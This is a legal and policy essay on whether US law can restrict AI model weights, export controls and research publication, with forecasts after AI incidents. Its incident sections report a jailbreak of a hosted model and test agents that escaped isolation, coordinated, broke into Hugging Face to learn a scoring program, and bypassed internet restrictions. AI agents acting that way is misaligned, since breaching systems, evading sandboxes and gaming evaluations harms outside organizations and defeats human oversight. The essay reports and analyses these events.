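| Stored weights | Information kept like a material | Storage and transfer | Partly, while few companies hold them | Easily, once they have access | Weak |
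| Hosted model | Activity | Access and use | Yes, by customer and request | They can copy answers but not the model | Weak for rules on access, strong for rules on content |
| Source code | Information | Before release | No | Easily | Strong, but weaker against rules on what the code does |
| Published weights | Information that works like a tool | Before release | No | Easily | Unsettled |
| Paper on a training method | Information | Before publication | No | Easily | Very strong |

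Published model weights are the hardest part to classify. Most people download them to use the model, which makes them seem like equipment. But publishing them is also a way of sharing research, and a rule against it would stop someone from releasing information to the public.

### What the courts decided about computer code

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued.

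In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. It held that the export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a license and did not provide for prompt court review. It did not decide whether the same protection applied to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs.

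The ruling no longer has legal force. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a license for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

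The Sixth Circuit also recognized that code makes a computer do things, so it told the trial judge to apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the government to satisfy than the test for laws that target ideas. The government must show that its rule furthers a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and that it restricts speech no more than that interest requires. The court did not decide whether the encryption rules met this test, because the government had just changed them.

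The restriction in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) survived that test. Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. A 1998 copyright law banned the distribution of such tools, and eight film studios sued. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order barring Corley from posting it or knowingly linking to it. The judges reasoned that the law targeted what the program did and would have applied whatever ideas the code conveyed. They also thought the speed of copying on the internet strengthened the case for control.

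A dispute over gun designs came closer to the question of published weights. In 2013 the State Department told a Texas company, Defense Distributed, to take down files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol, because posting them might be an unlicensed export. The company sued, and in 2016 a divided Fifth Circuit panel refused to suspend the rules while the case continued. It reasoned that files posted online would stay there forever, while the company would only be delayed if it later won. Judge Warren had weighed the risks of a mistake in much the same way in the *Progressive* case. The government settled in 2018, so the Fifth Circuit never decided whether the files were protected speech.

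None of these rulings fully protected publishers of code. A restriction is much easier to defend if it concerns what a file does and the publisher can still explain the underlying ideas in another way.

### Whether weights are speech

In 2024 a Commerce Department agency invited comments on how to regulate powerful models with widely available weights. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla led a comment that many civil society groups and academics signed. Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that the signers relied on the source code cases and warned that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

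People who see model weights as closer to speech can point out that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that other laboratories can check claims about a model much more easily if they have its weights. Biologists made a similar argument for publishing their methods in full. The Supreme Court also said in 2011 that creating and sharing information is speech, in a case about prescription records, which are data rather than expressive writing.

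The best argument for protecting weights as speech is that the government may restrict them for the same reason it might restrict a paper. If officials ban a model because it explains how to make a virus more contagious, they are worried about what its users will learn. By contrast, the Second Circuit could treat the DVD program as a tool because its danger lay in opening discs rather than teaching anyone anything.

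One argument against treating weights as speech is that a training process sets them, whereas a programmer chooses each line of source code, often partly so that other programmers can follow it. Nobody can read an idea off a list of 400 billion numbers. If the developer can't release the weights, it can still publish its code and a paper on its methods, which explain its ideas better. The Lawfare essay that described the Mozilla comment disagreed with it and also argued against treating weights as speech.

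This persuades me that weights deserve less protection than a paper, but not that they deserve none. Researchers learn from weights with the right software, much as a musician learns from a recording that no one could read by eye. It also matters less than it seems that no person chose the numbers. Nobody chooses the individual readings in weather data either, and a law against publishing those would plainly raise a free speech problem.

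Recent rulings have come close to the question without answering it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death, and a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that a model's output is speech (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026). The case then settled. Lyons argued that many chatbot outputs are protected, as did *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom. Protecting a model's answers would not automatically protect its weights, but it would make it harder to defend a rule that restricts the weights because of those answers.

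In a second case, Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Institute for Law & AI reported that in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law, but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on First Amendment grounds. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Forcing a company to publish facts raises different issues from stopping it publishing, but the judge's comment suggests that courts will take developers' speech claims seriously.

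As of April 2026, scholars had not settled whether model weights count as protected expression. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still asking the question in *Securing the Weights*.

#### Two possible laws

The wording of a law on published weights would matter a great deal. If Congress banned the release of any model that "provides information useful for creating a pathogen", a judge would probably treat the ban as a restriction on content and apply strict scrutiny, as with a ban on virus papers. The law would also cover almost any capable model, because a good explanation of basic microbiology is useful for creating a pathogen.

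Congress could instead require developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before releasing its weights, and to withhold them if the model could carry out a cyberattack by itself. This law would concern what the model does, so the government could rely on the DVD ruling. The government would still have to show that the test measures a real danger and that a milder rule would not work. The law would also need clear standards and quick access to a court, because the panel in Bernstein's case objected to officials' discretion.

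The cyberattack law is easier to defend because the model itself does the damage. With biological weapons, a person still has to read the model's instructions and carry them out in a laboratory, which makes the model more like a manual. The government may therefore find it hardest to restrict weights because of biological weapons, the risk biosecurity officials care about most.

### The export rule that exempted published weights

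In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the government restricted exports of model weights for the first time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most export licensing, explained its concern in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), often called the AI Diffusion Rule. It feared that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give people without expertise the protocols and troubleshooting advice to make a weapon.

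The rule covered unpublished ("closed") model weights if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. BIS considered training computation a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025). Developers needed a license to send such weights anywhere in the world, but companies based in the United States and 18 allied jurisdictions could send them to most countries without one if the recipient stored them securely. This exception did not apply to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also claimed authority over closed models that foreign companies had trained on chips covered by its rules.

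BIS worried that anyone who copied the weights could send them anywhere instantly. Publishing the weights would also make them available everywhere, but the rule did not apply to published weights. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) emphasized that the rule did not "in any way inhibit" their publication. A developer therefore needed a license, which it would probably not get, to send its model's weights to a laboratory in Beijing, but it could post the same weights online for anyone to download, including that laboratory.

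BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best published one. This made sense because there is little point in guarding a model when people can download a better one for free. But it meant that each time a developer published the weights of a more powerful model, the rule would cover fewer closed models.

The exemption for published weights has a legal explanation and a practical one. Export rules generally don't cover publicly available information, and the exemption used the existing definition of "published". Requiring a license for publication would also have invited a case like Bernstein's. But according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), another law firm's analysis, BIS left out open models because they were smaller. If officials thought the most dangerous models were all closed, they had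 little reason to risk a lawsuit over the others. The exemption is therefore consistent with the First Amendment explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

The control on weights never took effect in practice, because BIS announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. Chip companies had complained that the rule would hold back AI development, and European officials feared losing access to chips. The Trump administration abandoned the control on weights along with the much more contentious limits on chip sales, and free speech does not seem to have been the main objection to either.

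The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally removed most of it, including the entry for model weights, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that BIS also gave up its claim over weights that companies had trained abroad. General export rules, such as those on embargoed countries and weapons programs, can still apply to unpublished weights.

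The administration's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models also leaves out open-weight models, according to a leaked detail reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. The White House finished the framework in August 2026 but did not plan to release the text. Tech Brew suggested that the administration might want more American open models after a controversy over Chinese ones. If so, officials are not restricting publication partly because they want more of it, which was also one reason for Reagan's policy on fundamental research.

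### Tighter rules on chips

BIS removed the control on weights in the same document that tightened the rules on chips. The new rule addresses remote access. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries, so that only the results of the computation crossed the border.

BIS now requires a license to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed, to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100 chips would exceed this limit. At full speed, that many chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company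 that stayed under the limit at one data center could not quickly train a leading model there. It could still rent from several unconnected data centers.

A chip seller must find out who its customer's customers are and who owns them. If a data center customer won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows about a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. BIS also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers will pass them on, although many American-owned recipients are exempt.

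Chip suppliers, like suppliers of select agents, have to check the recipient. But the chip rules restrict foreign access, not domestic possession, so an American company needs no license to own 100,000 chips. The remote access rule does not cover data centers in the United States.

The new rule may be open to challenge on grounds unrelated to speech. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside the export rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. It now argues that a 2023 rule already covered some remote access arrangements.

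BIS has also loosened some chip rules. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and that an independent US laboratory has tested the chips. The government can relax or tighten chip controls within a year because it can see what it is controlling, but it could not take back model weights that it had allowed a developer to publish.

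### What federal money can reach

Grants gave the government influence over biologists, although its share of US basic research funding fell from the 53 percent reported to Congress in 2013 to around 40 percent by 2022, according to the National Science Foundation. The government has much less influence as a funder of AI. Stanford's AI Index reported $109 billion of private investment in American AI in 2024 and found that companies produced nearly 90 percent of that year's notable models. The $100 million that the National Science Foundation announced for university AI institutes in July 2025 was less than a thousandth of the private total.

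Grants can still affect university research. The government also gives academics free computing time, and it could refuse that time to anyone training a model on dangerous biological data. This would be a condition on an activity, like a rule about which virus experiments a grant may pay for. A condition against publishing the weights of a federally funded model would be closer to the clause that Stanford defeated in 1991, unless a court decided that weights were not speech. Agencies could not use the July 2026 policy on high-risk biology to set such conditions unless the government extended it to more computational work.

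The federal government buys from the companies that build the leading models. In 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. An agency can require a supplier to protect its model weights, accept outside testing or report security breaches, because a buyer may insist on a secure product. In July 2025 President Trump used purchasing to influence what models tell their users, ordering agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

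The government would have much more trouble using contracts to control models it does not buy. A company could sell agencies a version that met their terms and offer everyone else a different one. If an agency refused to do business with any company that published weights, it would have to contend with the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling on speech outside a funded program. Contracts also give officials no control over developers that don't want federal business, which may include many of the foreign companies that publish their models.

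Export controls on chips briefly gave the government something closer to the influence it has over virologists. Under the January 2025 rule, foreign data center operators that met American security standards could import far more chips than others. They needed chips as virologists need grants, and had to accept the government's terms to get them. BIS removed that system in November 2026, along with the control on weights.

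## What controls AI incidents have produced, and what a larger shock could produce

The export control on model weights never took effect, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers against two finished AI models. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that passed questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model. It also offered the same underlying model, with some of those safeguards removed, to a smaller group of customers under the name Mythos 5.

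On the evening of June 12, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The suspension lasted 18 days.

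### Why Commerce acted against Fable 5

The reason was a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes both positions. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Commerce's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

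Commerce partly relaxed the restrictions on Mythos on June 26 and lifted the rest on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

#### Whether using a model is an export

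Commerce had sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular transaction. Officials can issue these letters immediately, without the public comment that a new regulation normally requires. Just Security noted that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the June order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most advanced models).

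The legal basis was weak in places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people from every country. Commerce also had to treat using the model as an export. That was hard to justify even under the deemed export rule, which covers technology shared with foreigners inside the United States, because Fable customers receive only answers to questions, not the weights or code. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted Commerce already had that power.

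Commerce could reply that access to Fable gives the technology away, because a rival company can train its own model on a very large number of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay disputes this argument by comparing it to the treatment of object code. Engineers can, with much effort, work back from a program's object code to its source code, yet the rules do not count giving a foreigner object code in the United States as an export.

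Rozenshtein described a narrower theory, under which some of a model's answers would be controlled technology if they helped someone develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. That would bring export law much closer to regulating speech. On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued, arguing among other things that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade controls. Commerce lifted the order a week later.

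The June order supports the view that agencies use the powers they already have. It is hard to reconcile with the view that governments act only after someone has been hurt, because neither side claimed that anyone had used the jailbreak in an attack. The order worked only because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and had not published the weights.

But one order may not indicate a settled policy. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labeling it a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Officials may have targeted Anthropic partly because of that dispute.

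The administration also made a request that resembled HHS's 2011 request to the journals. On June 26 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that at the government's request his company would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved. The journals could refuse without penalty, but OpenAI had reason to doubt that it could refuse as safely, because Commerce had just cut off a competitor's customers.

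The White House had announced a milder approach that same month. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* that the president had asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own, such as by writing and running programs. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the break-in and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

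OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions, the company announced a wider pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the release of one of them, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, and paused some of its riskier work. These decisions were costly, but the companies made them voluntarily and can reverse them.

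Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but Axios reported that its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the inquiry can't simply be counted as a response. The FTC can end an investigation with an order that binds a company for years, but the agency polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has no general authority over research.

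On September 29, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do, hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. He also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

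A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026), a Czech news report from early December, the force is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. The companies have since agreed to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and they want the independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

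The accord is similar to the statement that journal editors published in 2003. Officials took part in both, and both relied on self-regulation. The accord provides for outside auditors, which the editors never accepted, but it sets no legal penalty for a company that dismisses them.

The strictest new federal rule that autumn, the November rule on remote access to chips, responded to a different shock. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to issue the rule, and WilmerHale took the announcement as a sign that agencies disagreed even about this control on a material.

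### State and European laws

The main laws that bind AI developers predate the Hugging Face break-in. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Companies that offer the most powerful models in Europe must assess the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

California's SB 53, a September 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In December 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers had to start registering in November 2026, according to WXXI News. Illinois has a law on audits, SB 315.

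The European, California and New York laws do not require scientists to get permission before publishing a paper. The EU's Act excludes models developed solely for scientific research, and the two states regulate companies that build very large models. But the EU's duties apply to a developer that publishes the weights of one of the most powerful models. The developer must keep managing risks from a model it can no longer withdraw or monitor, and may find this so difficult that it decides not to publish, even though the law does not forbid it.

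### Bills for the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but a Republican president can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes more than a dozen proposals. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and it has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend a company's work on a frontier model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would give the government a clear statutory basis for something like the Fable order.

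Other proposals would apply to models and software rather than research papers. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to be able to shut down their systems. Senator Mark Warner would prohibit software designed to bypass a model's safety controls. His proposal closely resembles the law on DVD-copying tools that the Second Circuit upheld in 2001. It might therefore well survive a First Amendment challenge, at least if it covered working programs and left researchers free to describe how jailbreaks work.

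The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that it would pause development of any model trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had written safety rules. This compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the 2025 export rule on model weights. Some violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

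The bill comes closest to a ban on publishing weights. It would require companies to get government authorization to develop or distribute the most advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Posting weights online distributes a model, so a developer could challenge that requirement as a prior restraint.

Neither the House nor the Senate version has left committee, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill then, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The president is unlikely to sign it, since his Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

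Voters have had more effect on data centers than on AI models. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) cites a count of about 45 local ballot measures on data centers in November, of which about 33 restrictive ones passed. Crowell & Moring puts the number passed at more than 40. Voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. Their votes could still limit AI development because towns can refuse permission for data centers, although they have no say over models.

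### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Fear of AI-assisted pathogens has led even the heads of AI companies to ask for controls on materials. In June 2026, Altman, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed an open letter urging Congress to regulate companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA. The Nobel laureate David Baker and the cryptographer Martin Hellman also signed, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

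The signatories want DNA sellers to check each order for dangerous sequences, confirm that the customer is legitimate and keep records that investigators can use after an attack. Many sellers already screen orders voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that does not. The Decoder reports that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. If a novice can get expert advice from a model, the DNA order may be one of the last points where someone else can notice what he is doing.

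Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in February 2026. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* reports that the bill would require sellers to screen both orders and customers, with an exemption for clearly harmless material. The bill was still pending in June and, like the others, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

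The letter does not face the opposition that usually delays such a rule, and at least two DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed it. A legal requirement would stop their competitors from saving money by not screening. It would also suit the AI companies, since DNA sellers would bear the cost and the law would not limit what a model may tell its users. That doesn't make the proposal bad, but the AI companies' support for it is weak evidence that they would accept similar rules for themselves.

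Officials have also tried to reach DNA sellers through research grants. In 2024 the White House science office published a framework under which federally funded scientists would buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research told the office to revise or replace it. Because the framework was a funding condition, it could not bind private buyers without grants. A statute would cover them too. It would also partly close a gap in the July 2026 policy, which exempts most computational work, because someone who designed a virus on a computer would still need to obtain its DNA.

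### Four possible shocks

The four forecasts here are judgements about how the government would respond to a much worse AI incident. They assume that officials will behave largely as they did after biological shocks, when Congress put controls on whatever the attacker had used and agencies relied on the powers they already had.

#### An attack with stolen weights

If thieves stole a leading model's weights from its developer and used the model to shut down hospital computers, Congress would probably pass something like the select agent rules. Companies with powerful unpublished models would have to register, meet security standards, vet the people with access to the weights and report thefts.

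Congress could do this under its power to regulate commerce, but the Commerce Department could act sooner. Rozenshtein considers model weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security could restore the control on weights that it removed in November. The companies would be unlikely to bring a First Amendment challenge.

The main obstacle would be staffing. An export control on weights would apply to researchers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem. The select agent program offers a better model because it checks each person's record, though a similar check for weights would not recover the stolen copy.

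The forecast would be wrong if developers still faced only voluntary standards a year after the attack. It would also be wrong if Congress used the theft as a reason to ban the publication of weights.

#### An attack with open weights

If the attackers used a model that anyone can download, the obvious response would be to require developers to test powerful models before publishing the weights. But a US law could not easily force a Chinese company to do this, so if the model were Chinese, the most likely binding control would apply to American businesses that host it or rent out computers to run it.

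To restrict a foreign AI model, the president might start with Executive Order 13873, a 2019 order aimed at communications technology from foreign adversaries. That order relies on a sanctions law that forbids controls on informational materials, a limit that helped defeat Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Congress later passed a TikTok law, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A statute would therefore be a safer legal basis than an order.

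If an American developer had published the weights, Congress could write an effective rule only by regulating release. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power might be enough to do this if "deployment" includes publishing weights. The developer would probably sue on First Amendment grounds, and an administration that left open-weight models out of its voluntary reviews might not want such a rule.

This shock is the most likely of the four to produce a binding rule on publication. The forecast of controls on hosting would be wrong if Congress required a license to publish any powerful model and an appeals court upheld the requirement.

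#### A pathogen made with AI help

If investigators traced an outbreak to someone who had used a chatbot for laboratory advice, Congress would very probably require DNA sellers to screen orders. A bipartisan bill would do this, some sellers support it, and it has a clear constitutional basis because selling DNA molecules is commerce. HHS could add the pathogen to the select agent list without waiting for Congress.

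The practical obstacle is that buyers could evade screening by ordering from abroad, splitting a sequence between several companies or using a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratories. Congress could require screening software on such machines, but it could not control every foreign seller.

Lawmakers would also want to restrict what chatbots say about dangerous germs. A rule requiring developers to test their models and report the results would be easier to defend than a list of forbidden subjects. This is the most likely of the four forecasts. It would be wrong if Congress regulated models' answers and left DNA sellers alone, or if screening was still voluntary two years after the outbreak.

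#### A dangerous method in a published paper

Suppose a university team publishes a training method that lets a small group build a dangerous model for a hundredth of the usual cost. As with the H5N1 papers, a manuscript would have caused the shock before anyone had been hurt. Unless the team had warned officials, thousands of people would have read the paper before the government knew about it.

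The government would most likely tighten its control of computing power. BIS could lower the caps on foreign customers' computing power under its existing rules, though its legal authority to control remote access is open to challenge. A new statute could require American data centers to identify anyone who trains a large model. The superintelligence bill would let the head of its new department adjust the 10^25 threshold each year, which shows that its drafters expected better methods to make a fixed number obsolete.

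But such a method would weaken this control. If a dangerous model needed only a hundredth of the usual computing power, a threshold low enough to catch it would also cover much ordinary research and business. Officials might conclude that no rule would work and limit themselves to asking other scientists not to publish improvements.

The forecast for this case is the least certain of the four. The forecast would prove wrong if a judge blocked a paper on AI training, as Judge Warren blocked the article on the hydrogen bomb, or if Congress required scientists to submit AI manuscripts for review.

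### Why AI might not follow the biological pattern

The Fable order is good evidence that AI policy could develop differently. The government made a company withdraw its best product because of a disputed risk, without a new statute or a reported victim. No US response to a biological shock since 1995 was as sudden, except the 2014 pause, which applied only to research the government funded.

Most leading AI developers don't depend on federal grants, so the government can't control their work through funding conditions, as it has with biological research. Officials therefore have to choose between voluntary promises and rules that bind the whole industry. Such rules are more likely to affect people who publish.

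Public pressure is stronger as well. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their vote for Congress. Some developers are also asking for regulation. In June, shortly before the Fable order, Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside testing found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favoritism.

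There are reasons to expect less change. Commerce lifted its order after 18 days, the September accord is voluntary, and the president opposes mandatory licensing. The companies that support regulation have mostly discussed the release of their own models and the screening of DNA orders, and have not asked the government to review scientific papers.

The biggest political difference may be that AI developers don't have a common interest in open publication. Biologists and journal editors did, even though they disagreed about particular papers. Some AI developers sell access to models whose weights they keep secret, while others give their weights away. A company that sells access would lose little if Congress restricted open weights, and it might have fewer competitors. Some of the best-funded developers could therefore support restricting the researchers and companies that publish weights.
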